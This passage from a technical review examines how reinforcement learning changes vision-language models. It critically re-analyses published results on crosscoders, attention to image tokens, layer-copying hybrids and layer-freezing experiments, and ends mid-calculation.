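A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features from a large dictionary, using only a few features at a time. Researchers then look at the images or words that activate a feature to work out what it represents. One feature might respond to axis labels, for example. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the cold-start and RL models for the same token. In a simple version, the crosscoder computes

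f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + c)

ĥ₁ = D₁f + b₁ and ĥ₂ = D₂f + b₂

where f lists how active each feature is, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ₁ and ĥ₂ are reconstructions of the two hidden states. The matrices E and D and the constants b and c are learned. Training makes the reconstructions as accurate as possible while keeping most features inactive.

Each feature has one column in D₁ and another in D₂, which hold its contribution to each model's hidden state. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that researchers use the lengths of these columns to find features that belong mostly to one model. One way to write the comparison is

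r = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A feature with columns of length 0.9 and 1.1 has r = 0.55, so both models have it. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1.9, r is 0.95 and the feature is almost exclusive to the RL model. If a feature like the second one responds to axis labels, that would be a clue that reinforcement learning changed how the model reads charts.

Researchers have used crosscoders to study the effects of reinforcement learning and to compare models that process images, but in separate work. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning, but the models handle only text. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses crosscoders on models that process images, but compares each model with a compressed version of itself. For encoders alone, *SAVERA* (2026)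 describes earlier work that used a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE to track how visual concepts change when a vision model is adapted to new tasks.

A crosscoder for a cold-start model and its RL successor would have to be very accurate, because the differences may be small. The compression study accepted dictionaries that explained at least 70% of the variation in the hidden states, but the differences that change the RL model's behaviour could lie entirely in the unexplained part. One could check by replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions and measuring how much of the RL model's advantage on image questions remains.

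## Measuring attention to the image and testing whether it matters

Inside the backbone, information can pass from the visual tokens to the words of an answer only through attention. If reinforcement learning improves the backbone's use of the image, as the probes suggest, the attention weights are an obvious place to look. More attention to the image does not necessarily produce better answers, so researchers also change the attention directly and check whether the answers change.

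### Two ways to count attention

Each backbone layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. A head's attention mass on the image is the sum of its attention weights on the visual tokens. For example, if the input has 240 visual tokens and 60 text tokens, and a head's weights on the 240 visual tokens add up to 0.20, then 20% of that head's attention is on the image.

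Li and colleagues compute, for each layer,

A(R → V) = (1 / (|H| |R| |V|)) Σ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the sum runs over the heads H, the reasoning tokens R and the visual tokens V. They call the result attention mass, but dividing by |V| turns it into the average weight of a single visual token, which is 0.20/240 = 0.00083 in the example. The division makes no difference when two models receive the same image.

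Zhang and colleagues use relative attention per token:

relative attention = average weight of an image token / average weight of any token

The average over all 300 tokens is 1/300 = 0.00333, so the image scores 0.00083/0.00333 = 0.25. The text tokens average 0.80/60 = 0.0133 and score 4.0.

The two measures diverge as an answer gets longer. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, its mass on the image is 240/300 = 0.80 at the end of the prompt and 240/600 = 0.40 after the model has written another 300 tokens. Its relative attention is 1 both times. Some of any fall in attention mass during a long answer therefore comes from the added tokens alone.

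### How much attention rises

In all three recipes that Li and colleagues studied, the RL model's reasoning tokens attend more to the image than the cold-start model's do. The increase occurs in the mid and late layers, while the early layers hardly change. This is one of the few effects that the three recipes share.

Zhang and colleagues followed relative attention over the course of training. For image tokens it rose from 0.340 to 0.358, and for text tokens it fell from 2.698 to 2.660, with the largest shift in the later layers. They treat the opposite movements as confirmation of each other, but one follows from the other. Attention weights add up to one, so if p is the proportion of tokens that belong to the image,

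p × (image score) + (1 − p) × (text score) = 1

This equation also shows that the change is small. The starting scores give p = 0.72, so the image initially received about 0.72 × 0.340 = 24.5% of the attention. The final scores give 25.8%. These shares are approximate because they assume all inputs have the same mix of tokens, but the image evidently gained only about one percentage point.

### The two models write different answers

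Li and colleagues measured attention while each model wrote its own answer. The RL model may simply write more of the kind of text that requires looking at the image.

Suppose both models give the image 30% of their attention when they describe a chart and 5% when they calculate. The cold-start model writes 20 tokens of description and 80 of calculation, so its average is 10%. The RL model writes 40 and 60, so its average is 15%. Average attention to the image has risen by half, although both models would attend to the image equally if they were given the same text.

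The remedy is to run both models over the same written answers and record the attention at each token. The difference then splits into two parts:

total change = (RL − cold-start, both on the RL model's text) + (cold-start on the RL model's text − cold-start on its own text)

The first part comes from the new weights and the second from the new wording. In the example, they are zero and 5 points, respectively. The calculation takes little compute because neither model has to generate anything. Repeating it with the cold-start model's text would be worthwhile, since the models might differ more on one kind of text than on the other.

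This problem matters less for Zhang and colleagues' figures because they measured attention on questions that call for a single number or the name of an object, which leaves little room for differences in wording.

### Adding a constant to image attention

To test whether attention affects the answers, Zhang and colleagues took the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and added a constant λ to the attention scores of image tokens before the softmax:

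softmax(QKᵀ / √d + λM) V

M is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. The constant multiplies the weight of every image token by e^λ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. If the image's share was s, it becomes

s′ = s e^λ / (s e^λ + 1 − s)

With s = 0.20 and λ = 0.5, e^λ is 1.65, so the new share is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.80), or about 29%. With λ = 5 it would be 97%. The attention on every image token in a head increases by the same factor, so if the head attends mostly to the wrong bar of a chart, adding the constant gives that bar even more weight.

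They chose λ by cross-validation from nine values between 0 and 5, of which the smallest nonzero value was 0.25. By the same formula, a λ of about 0.07 in every layer would reproduce the shift from 24.5% to 25.8% that came with reinforcement learning. Any nonzero value on their list would produce a larger shift, even if applied to only half the layers.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the number of images in brackets. Without the constant, the model answered 28.9%, 82.2%, 25.0% and 78.8% of the questions correctly in the four environments.

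| Tokens and layers that receive the constant | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, later half | +5.0 (9) | +1.1 (2) | +2.9 (4) | +1.8 (14) |
| Image tokens, early layers | +2.8 (5) | −0.6 (−1) | +1.4 (2) | +0.3 (2) |
| Image tokens, all layers | +5.0 (9) | 0 | +1.4 (2) | +1.9 (15) |
| Text tokens, later half | −5.6 (−10) | −4.4 (−8) | −0.7 (−1) | 0 |
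| All prompt tokens, later half | +1.7 (3) | −0.6 (−1) | +1.4 (2) | +0.1 (1) |

The image counts follow from the test set sizes in the appendix, which are 180 for FrozenLake and EzPoints, 140 for Sokoban and 160 for Navigation. The percentages for the first three environments give whole numbers of images, but those for Navigation don't, since 80.50% of 160 is 128.8. The Navigation percentages do give whole numbers out of the full set of 800 images, so that test probably included the training images as well.

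None of the gains in the first row is large compared with the sampling error. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard errors of the four differences are about 4.9, 4.0, 5.3 and 2.0 points. The real errors are probably smaller because the same images appear in both tests. The FrozenLake gain would be strong evidence if the constant corrected nine answers and made none wrong (p = 0.004), but weak evidence if it corrected 20 and made 11 wrong (p = 0.15).

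The evidence about which layers matter is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the constant works best in the later layers. Placing it in the later half does better than placing it in the early layers by 4, 3, 2 and 12 images. Compared with placing it in all layers, the later half ties in FrozenLake, does better by two images in EzPoints and Sokoban, and does worse by one in Navigation.

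The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much the results can change for no meaningful reason. Adding the same number to every attention score leaves the softmax unchanged, so adding a constant to the scores of all prompt tokens can't affect the first token of the answer. It can only reduce the attention that later tokens give to words the model has already written. With answers this short, it should do almost nothing, yet the table's results changed by up to three images.

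The contrast between image and text tokens is more convincing. In the later half, favouring the image beats favouring the text by 19, 10, 5 and 14 images. The FrozenLake difference, 10.6 points, is more than two standard errors. So the balance between image and text probably affects the answers, though this experiment can't show in which layers.

### Does this explain the gain from reinforcement learning?

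Zhang and colleagues also added the constant to the RL checkpoints. In FrozenLake it raised accuracy by a further 3.9 to 7.8 points, about as much as the 5.0 points it added to the untrained model. If reinforcement learning worked mainly by correcting a shortage of attention to the image, the constant should have helped less after training.

They also trained the constant on a small set of image questions, with the model's own weights fixed. In Sokoban, this raised the relative attention of image tokens from 0.411 to 0.632. That increase is about twelve times the 0.018 increase that came with reinforcement learning, though the prompts may not be comparable. In FrozenLake, the trained constant raised the RL checkpoints' scores by 6.1 to 11.7 points.

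After reinforcement learning, attention could therefore still be shifted by much larger amounts, and doing so still helped. This suggests to me that most of the RL model's gain came from something else, for example better use of the information attention had already retrieved.

The intervention also only adds attention, so it shows that extra attention can improve an untrained model, but not that the RL model's advantage depends on its extra attention. To test that, one could subtract a constant from the RL model's image scores until the image's share of attention returned to its level before training, then check whether the model kept its advantage. The change in attention would then also be the same size as the one reinforcement learning made.

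### Longer reasoning and the image

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, find that reasoning models use the image less as they write. They took three vision-language models trained to reason, interrupted each one at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made it answer at once. Accuracy rose over the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

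They then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1. It attributed 55.23% to perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33.05% to logic. They count a perception error as recoverable if the model would have answered correctly at one or more earlier interruptions, and report a figure of 32.35%. That is probably a share of all errors, because they also describe most of the perception errors as recoverable. They acknowledge that this measure is loose. A model that guessed independently at each of four interruptions on a four-option question would be right at least once 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

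To explain the decline, Tian and colleagues summed the attention that each new token gives to the image and averaged it over the layers. This attention fell almost to zero as the answer grew longer, which they call visual forgetting. The plot covers one randomly chosen problem and at most 250 tokens. Part of the fall occurs because a fixed total of attention is divided among more tokens as the text grows, but that alone would not bring the image's share close to zero.

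Their intervention is better evidence. They reinserted the image at four points in the reasoning, and average accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Prompts such as "I have to look back" helped less.

This doesn't contradict the rise that Li and colleagues found, because they compare two models, whereas Tian and colleagues follow one model through an answer. For example, attention to the image might fall from 30% to 10% over the cold-start model's answer and from 35% to 15% over the RL model's. The RL model would then attend more to the image at every point, even though its attention also declined.

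### More attention with less focus

The total also leaves out which part of the image receives the attention. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, measured this on TextVQA, using boxes that mark the region containing the answer:

focus = average weight of a token in the relevant region / average weight of an image token

Suppose 12 of the 240 visual tokens cover the tallest bar in a chart. Before training, the image gets 20% of the attention and the bar gets 6%, so the focus is (6/12) / (20/240) = 6. After training, the image gets 30% and the bar still gets 6%, so the focus falls to (6/12) / (30/240) = 4. Attention to the image has risen by half, but all of the increase has gone to tokens outside the bar.

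Peng and colleagues tested seven models on 1,450 questions. Focus was higher when the answer was correct. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered both its focus and its accuracy compared with asking for a direct answer, while pointing it towards the relevant region raised both.

They describe this as attention scattering during reasoning, but they measured it at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. So they found that an instruction to reason changes how the model reads the image from the start. They also compared prompts, not checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so a model might become more focused during training and still do worse when asked to reason.

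They also looked at how widely each head spreads its attention within the image, using the entropy

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is visual token i's share of the head's attention to the image. Equal attention to four tokens gives an entropy of 1.39. If one token gets 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. Heads that gave more attention to the image also tended to spread it more widely, with a correlation above 0.9 in all five models tested.

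If reinforcement learning mostly strengthened heads of this kind, total attention would rise and average focus would fall. The correlation can't show that training has this effect, because it compares different heads in the same model, but it is a good reason to measure focus as well as total attention. Zhang and colleagues show FrozenLake maps in which the later layers concentrate on a hole, an encouraging result but only an illustration. One could apply the focus measure to the public cold-start and RL checkpoints, again with identical text.

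### The heads that return to the image

Averages over whole layers can hide the few heads that do most of the visual processing. Peng and colleagues selected five heads per layer whose attention to the image was high and concentrated, and blocked their attention to the visual tokens. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TextVQA fell from 86.9% to 40.5%. Blocking five random heads per layer left it at 87.0%.

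Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, looked for the moments when a model returns to the image in the middle of its reasoning. They average the attention mass on the image over the heads of the middle layers and compare each token with the 16 before it:

zₜ = max(0, mₜ − baseline) / baseline

Here mₜ is the attention mass on the image at token t, and the baseline is its average over the preceding tokens. A high z marks a revisit to the image. If the baseline is 10% and 18% of the current token's attention goes to the image, z is 0.8. If attention falls below the baseline, z is zero.

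Blocking attention to the image at the strongest revisits lowered accuracy on HallusionBench by an average of 4.8 points across Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Blocking it at random other tokens lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Since revisits are by definition moments of raised attention, blocking them probably also removes more attention in total, and a fairer control would remove the same amount elsewhere. Boosting attention instead avoids this problem. In answers that had gone wrong, boosting image attention where a revisit would be expected raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while boosting it at random places lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

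Kang and colleagues then ranked the heads by their share of the attention to the image during revisits. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top ten are all in the middle layers, from 12 to 16 (counting from zero). The top head, in layer 13, accounts for 9.3% of this attention, and blocking it alone lowers the HallusionBench score by 1.8 points. The top heads in the other two models are at similar depths.

This location is partly a result of the method, which defines revisits using a signal from the middle layers only. If a late head returned to the image at other moments, the method would not count that as a revisit. The method also ranks heads by their attention during revisits, not by how much that attention exceeds their usual level, so a head that always attends to the image can rank highly.

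The same measurements show how the heads shift with training. Kang and colleagues compared the model before reinforcement learning with one trained by ordinary GRPO and one trained by their own method, RECAP. Instead of giving every token the same credit, as GRPO does, RECAP passes the final reward backwards through the answer, reducing it a little at each token but less at revisits, so the steps leading up to a revisit receive more credit. The table gives the share of revisit attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that comes from the leading heads:

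| Heads | Before reinforcement learning | After GRPO | After RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Top 10 | 34% | 38% | 54% |
| Top 20 | 51% | 53% | 72% |
| Top 50 | 77% | 78% | 89% |

The main text gives the top-ten share as more than 40% across the three models, while the appendix gives at least 53%, so the exact level is uncertain. The comparison between methods is clearer, since ordinary GRPO changed the share by only 4 percentage points (±3) and RECAP changed it by 20.

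GRPO raised the HallusionBench score from 60.1 to 62.8 with almost no concentration of revisits in fewer heads, while RECAP raised it to 66.6. RECAP concentrated revisits in fewer heads by rewarding the steps around them, so this concentration should not be taken as a typical effect of reinforcement learning on a vision-language model.

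## Copying layers between checkpoints

A more direct way to find out which layers hold the improvement is to copy some of the RL model's layers into the cold-start model and see whether it gets better. Li and colleagues did this with the early, mid and late layers of the backbone:

1. Take the cold-start and RL models from one recipe.
2. For each third of the backbone, choose which of the two models supplies the layers.
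3. Copy all the attention, feed-forward and normalization weights of those layers, and do no further training.
4. Measure the vision, vision-to-reasoning and reasoning scores of the result.

Two choices for each third give 2³ = 8 combinations. Two are the original models and the other six are hybrids.

It is unclear whether the vision encoder was copied. The main text lists it among the parts that can be copied, but the appendix mentions only backbone layers. If the encoder was copied with the early layers, some of the effects on image questions attributed to those layers could come from the encoder. The reasoning score wouldn't be affected, because its questions have no images.

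### What success and failure mean

If a hybrid beats the cold-start model, the copied layers are enough to improve that model, but they may not be necessary for the gain. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, exchanged layers 13 to 18 between a medical language model and the general model it was made from. With the medical layers, the general model's accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. But the medical model's accuracy did not fall when it received the general model's layers (73.0% before, 73.8% after), so its other layers could evidently compensate.

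A failed hybrid is harder to interpret, because the layers may simply not fit together. Suppose the right answer to a question is 2x, where x is a quantity in the image. In the cold-start model, an early layer passes on x, a late layer leaves it alone, and the model answers x. Reinforcement learning then changes the early layer to pass on −x and the late layer to multiply by −2:

| Early layer | Late layer | Answer |
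|---|---|---|
| Cold-start | Cold-start | x |
| RL | RL | 2x (correct) |
| Cold-start | RL | −2x |
| RL | Cold-start | −x |

Both hybrids are further from the right answer than the cold-start model, although the RL model's improvement depends on both layers.

Real models can be incompatible in this way. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) transferred weights into Qwen3-VL-8B from a text model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Replacing all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the backbone lowered the MathVista score from 75.0% to 61.0%. Moving the weights only 5% of the way towards the text model's raised the score from 75.0% to 76.7%.

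Li and colleagues' hybrids should fit together better, since the RL model started from the cold-start model that receives its layers. There is also some evidence that weights trained with reinforcement learning combine better than those trained with SFT. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged text models trained for different tasks, and simple averaging reduced performance by 17% for the RL models and 22% for the SFT models.

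Copying weights tests whether what the layers have learned works in an older model, because the copied layers compute new outputs from the input they receive there. Copying hidden states doesn't test this, since a copied output is fixed for one prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) explains this difference for attention heads.

### Earlier merging work on perception and reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, had already used merging to look for perception and reasoning in different layers. They combined the backbone of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a vision-language model built on Llama 3, with a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics:

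merged weights = Llama 3 + 0.9 × (LLaVA − Llama 3) + 0.1 × (mathematics model − Llama 3)

With the best mathematics model, accuracy on MathVista's mathematical questions rose from 25.4% to 28.9%, while accuracy on its general questions fell from 51.7% to 48.7%.

To locate the mathematical gain, Chen and colleagues restored LLaVA's original attention or feed-forward weights in the merged model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematical questions fell more when they did this in later layers. They describe these as layer 5 onwards in one place and as roughly the last five layers in another, which are very different regions of a 32-layer model. They also replaced LLaVA's weights with those of the original Llama 3, one layer at a time, and accuracy on general questions fell most when they replaced early layers.

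They conclude that perception is mainly in the early layers and reasoning in the middle to late ones, much as in Li and colleagues' map of Qwen2.5-VL. But the mathematical skill came from a text model, so the experiment doesn't show which layers reinforcement learning on images changes.

### The six hybrids

The table gives the change from the cold-start model in points, in the order vision / vision-to-reasoning / reasoning. Two of the paper's printed changes don't match its scores, so all the changes here are recalculated from the scores.

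| Layers from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2 / +2 / −5 | +1 / +10 / +19 | −3 / 0 / +4 |
| Mid | −3 / +3 / +2 | −3 / +6 / −4 | 0 / +4 / +5 |
| Late | +1 / +3 / −5 | −3 / +4 / +4 | +2 / +2 / +3 |
| Early and mid | −2 / +8 / 0 | +1 / +4 / +4 | +1 / +2 / +3 |
| Early and late | −7 / 0 / −5 | −1 / +11 / +12 | +6 / −5 / +7 |
| Mid and late | −5 / +4 / +3 | −7 / +5 / +1 | +2 / +3 / +4 |
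| All (the RL model) | −5 / +6 / 0 | +6 / +8 / +2 | −5 / +3 / +7 |

Li and colleagues base their case on the hybrid with the RL model's mid and late layers. Across the three recipes, its vision-to-reasoning score rises by 4, 5 and 3 points, and its reasoning score rises by 3, 1 and 4. No other hybrid improves on both scores in all three. They conclude that reinforcement learning refines the mid and late layers in a way that carries over to another model.

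The RL model itself fails this test, because its reasoning score in OpenMMReasoner is the same as the cold-start model's. The hybrid's 3-point gain on that score therefore can't be part of an improvement from reinforcement learning. The hybrid with early and mid layers comes very close to passing. It gains 8, 4 and 2 points in vision-to-reasoning, and one more correct answer in OpenMMReasoner's reasoning test would have given it six gains too.

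### Could the pattern be chance?

The six gains are between 1 and 5 points, well within the sampling error of scores that probably rest on 100 questions each. The argument therefore depends on their all having the same sign. If the signs were independent coin flips, a given hybrid would show six gains with probability 1/64, and the probability that at least one of the six hybrids would do so is

1 − (63/64)⁶ = 0.09

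Even 9% is too low, because 28 of the table's 36 changes in vision-to-reasoning and reasoning are gains. One reason may be that all six hybrids in a recipe are compared with the same cold-start score, so if that score is low by chance, they all seem to improve.

We can allow for this by shuffling the six results at random within each score and recipe, as if the choice of layers made no difference. At least one hybrid then has six gains 75% of the time. Li and colleagues could reply that their weight comparison had already pointed to the mid and late layers, so only that hybrid should count. The chance that it has six gains is 1.6% if each result is a coin flip, but 15% with shuffling.

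### The early layers in MMR1

The largest change in the table comes from copying only the RL model's early layers into the MMR1 cold-start model, which raises its reasoning score from 60 to 79. That is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even among 36 changes.

The RL model scores only 62, so this hybrid is far better than both of the models it combines. We can't say that the early layers "contain" the gain from reinforcement learning, because that gain is 2 points and the hybrid's is 19. The combination must do something that neither original model does.

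Lee and colleagues found a milder case when they copied layers from a reasoning-trained version of Ministral 8B, a text model, into an instruction-tuned version. On 413 mathematics problems, the reasoning-trained model did worse than the instruction-tuned one, but the hybrid did better than both.

A hybrid might also score higher because it finishes more of its answers. Lee and colleagues found that their copied layers made solutions longer on average, and Ji and colleagues counted repetitive answers and answers that reached the length limit. Li and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor these counts for their hybrids, so the cause of the 19-point rise is still unknown.

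### The average effect of each third

Looking at one hybrid at a time wastes much of the data. For each third of the backbone, the eight models form four pairs that differ only in that third. Averaging the four differences gives a less noisy estimate of what copying it does:

| Third | Vision-to-reasoning (OpenMMReasoner, MMR1, ReVisual-R1) | Reasoning (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.5, +4.5, −2.25 | −2.5, +9, +2.25 |
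| Mid | +4, −0.5, +3.75 | +5, −8, +1.25 |
| Late | 0, +2, −0.75 | −1, 0, +2.25 |

The standard errors are at most about 3.5 points if we treat the scores as independent. The +9 and −8 effects for reasoning in MMR1 are more than twice that large, and no other effect is close to twice that large.

No third of the layers helps in every recipe. Copying the mid layers raises the reasoning score in all four of OpenMMReasoner's pairs and lowers it in all four of MMR1's. The late layers have almost no average effect on either score, which fits poorly with the claim that improvements are in both the mid and late layers. These averages can hide interactions between thirds, like the one in the toy example, but they don't depend on choosing the best hybrid.

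There may also be a mistake in the published scores. The hybrid with only late RL layers and the one with early and mid RL layers share no RL layers, yet their vision-to-reasoning and reasoning scores are identical in both MMR1 (50 and 64) and ReVisual-R1 (58 and 84). If each score independently had a one-in-ten chance of matching, all four would match about once in 10,000 cases. There are 45 ways to choose two hybrids and two recipes, so the chance of finding such a match in any of them is still only about 0.5%. Someone may have copied one set of numbers into the wrong column, and rerunning the hybrids would show whether the scores are correct.

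I think the table supports a more modest conclusion than Li and colleagues draw. Layers from the RL model generally work in the cold-start model without further training, and the vision-to-reasoning score rises in 15 of 18 cases. The mid layers are the most likely source of that rise in two recipes. Copying them alone adds 3, 6 and 4 points, about as much as copying the mid and late layers together. The evidence for the late layers is very weak, and the early layers can't be ruled out.

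### A stronger design

Lee and colleagues' experiments with text models show how to make the comparison more convincing. For six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models, they copied one chosen block of neighbouring layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one. They then copied blocks with the same number of layers from other positions and generated answers three times with each hybrid.

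The chosen blocks raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on a set of 87 mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. All three 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Blocks that didn't overlap the chosen ones lowered accuracy on average. The hybrids with the chosen blocks also still solved 91.9% of the problems that the receiving model could solve on its own, compared with 82.2% for the hybrids with non-overlapping blocks.

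Lee and colleagues chose the blocks by comparing how each layer's activations related to those of other layers before and after training. This measure barely correlated with the size of the weight changes. When they placed the blocks where the weights had changed most, average accuracy was lower in all 18 comparisons. The large mid-layer updates in Li and colleagues' recipes are therefore not a reliable guide to which layers are worth copying. But the text study can't show where reinforcement learning acts, because its Qwen and Llama donors had learned from another model's answers and its Ministral donors had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning.

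For a vision-language model with 28 layers, a researcher could copy each layer separately, then copy blocks of several widths at every position. Copying single layers would locate the changes most precisely, but their effects may be too small to measure, so the blocks are needed as well.

Copying random sets of layers would be a useful control. If the mid and late layers matter more than the others, copying those 18 layers should do better than copying most random sets of 18. The random sets should have the same number of junctions between the two checkpoints, since layers from different checkpoints may not work well together where they meet. The mid-and-late hybrid has only one junction, while the hybrid with early and late layers has two. Copying the mid and late layers from the cold-start model into the RL model would test whether those layers are necessary in the RL model.

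The tests also need more questions. Suppose a hybrid and the cold-start model disagree on 20% of the questions and the hybrid scores 4 points higher. The standard error of that gain is 4.5 points with 100 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. Ji and colleagues used 1,000 MathVista questions to compare two ways of transferring the text model's update. One method got 83 questions right that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 40, so the gain was 4.3 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.5.

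Li and colleagues' better method kept only the largest singular direction of each matrix's update, scaled to the size of the whole update. As a control, they tried ten sets of random directions of the same size, which averaged 74.05% on MathVista, compared with 81.0% for the largest directions. They also trained the text model with three different random seeds, and the gain was 4.0 to 4.3 points each time. They tested only one RL checkpoint per recipe.

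Whole layers may not be the best unit to copy either. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) compared types of matrix in text models and found that the attention output matrix was especially important for reasoning, although some of its evidence is qualitative. Ji and colleagues found a more even split between attention and feed-forward updates. Transferring only the attention updates raised the MathVista score from 75.0% to 79.4%, transferring only the feed-forward updates raised it to 78.8%, and transferring both raised it to 81.0%. A hybrid experiment could copy the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately to see whether they contribute at different depths.

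## Freezing layers or training only one

Copying layers tests weights after training. Researchers can also intervene during training by letting only some layers learn and measuring how much of the improvement still appears. Freezing a group of layers tests whether changing them is necessary for the improvement, and training only that group tests whether changing them is sufficient.

Both results are easiest to read as a share of the ordinary gain:

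surviving share = (restricted run − cold-start model) / (ordinary run − cold-start model)

If ordinary reinforcement learning raises a cold-start model's score from 50 to 60, the gain is 10 points. A run with the late layers frozen that reaches 58 keeps 8 of those 10 points, or 80% of the gain. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same ratio for runs that train only one layer and calls it that layer's contribution. These contributions need not add up to 100%, because several layers may each be able to learn the same thing.

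### How other layers compensate

Suppose a model reads a quantity x from an image and passes it through two layers, A and B, which multiply it by a and b. Both numbers start at 1, so the model answers x, but the right answer is 2x. If training reduces the squared error in small steps, it increases a and b equally until each reaches √2, about 1.41.

| Experiment | a | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
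| Before training | 1 | 1 | x |
| Ordinary training | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2x (correct) |
| Training with A frozen | 1 | 2 | 2x (correct) |
| Training with B frozen | 2 | 1 | 2x (correct) |
| Ordinary training, then A reset to its old value | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41x |

With A frozen, training still reaches the right answer, because B learns to double x on its own. But resetting A after ordinary training makes the answer wrong, because B then supplies only part of the factor of two. The trained model therefore depends on A's change, even though training could have succeeded without it.

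With only two layers, freezing one is the same as training the other alone. In a deeper model, training one layer alone means freezing all the others, so if it produces the whole gain, none of the others has to change. If two different layers can each produce the whole gain alone, no single layer has to change.

A run that trains only some layers is harder to interpret when it fails. Those layers may be unable to learn the skill, or they may just need more steps or a higher learning rate.

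### Freezing a third of the backbone

Li and colleagues ran the freezing test with GRPO and the OpenMMReasoner training code. They trained one cold-start model in four ways, with either no layers frozen or the early, middle or late third of the backbone frozen. The model is probably the 3B one, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the 7B hybrids.

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
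|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| RL, mid layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

With the late layers frozen, reasoning still rises from 26 to 34, as it does in ordinary training, and vision-to-reasoning rises from 21 to 27 instead of 29. These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that changes in the late layers are necessary and that preventing them "eliminates improvements" in both the three ability scores and the benchmarks. The Hugging Face model card also describes a pronounced drop in reasoning when the late layers are frozen, but it lists a reasoning score of 34 both with and without freezing.

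These are the surviving shares for the three measures on which ordinary training gained more than a point:

| Frozen layers | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 125% | 125% | 106% |
| Mid | 100% | 150% | 0% |
| Late | 75% | 100% | 88% |

The late-frozen model has the lowest vision-to-reasoning and reasoning scores of the three frozen runs, and Li and colleagues may have had that comparison in mind. But testing whether training the late layers is necessary requires comparing the late-frozen model with the ordinarily trained one, and those two differ by two points on one score and not at all on the other. The late layers don't stand out on the remaining benchmarks either. On MathVerse, all three frozen models score below the cold-start model, and the early-frozen one scores lowest. On MathVision, ordinary training lowers the score, so there is no gain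 for freezing to remove.

Freezing the mid layers leaves the gains in vision-to-reasoning and reasoning intact, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that freezing either the mid or the late layers largely removes the gains. But it lowers the vision score to 25, which is 8 points below ordinary training and 9 below the cold-start model. That would fit the map of the base model, where counting and grounding depend on the mid layers. However, if each score is based on 100 questions and we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 6 points. The vision score also falls when a model gets better at guessing from a black image, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model's vision got worse.

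Freezing the early layers gives the best result on four of the six measures, so training them may do some harm. The vision encoder shows a similar pattern in a different model family. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) compares training with a frozen and a trainable encoder in InternVL2.5-38B and InternVL3.0-38B, and the average score was higher with the frozen encoder in both. The paper suggests that training on long written reasoning may disturb the link between vision and language. At least in that recipe, the gain did not require changing the encoder.

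### How much one run can show

Li and colleagues give no error bars for the freezing experiment and mention no repeats or random seeds, so each row of the table most likely comes from a single training run. Even two runs with identical settings would end with different scores, because the model samples different answers and may see the questions in a different order. If that variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging three runs of each kind would reduce it to 1.6. The frozen models' vision-to-reasoning scores are all within 2 points of the score from ordinary training.

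The runs were also small. Each had 2,000 steps on two GPUs, with one question per GPU and four sampled answers per question. That comes to between 2,000 and 4,000 questions, depending on how the software counts a batch, whereas Zhang, Wu and colleagues used 74,000 examples for reinforcement learning in the original recipe. Many of those questions will have taught the model nothing. If it has a 26% chance of getting each answer right, as on the text problems, the probability that all four answers earn the same reward is

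0.26⁴ + 0.74⁴ = 0.30

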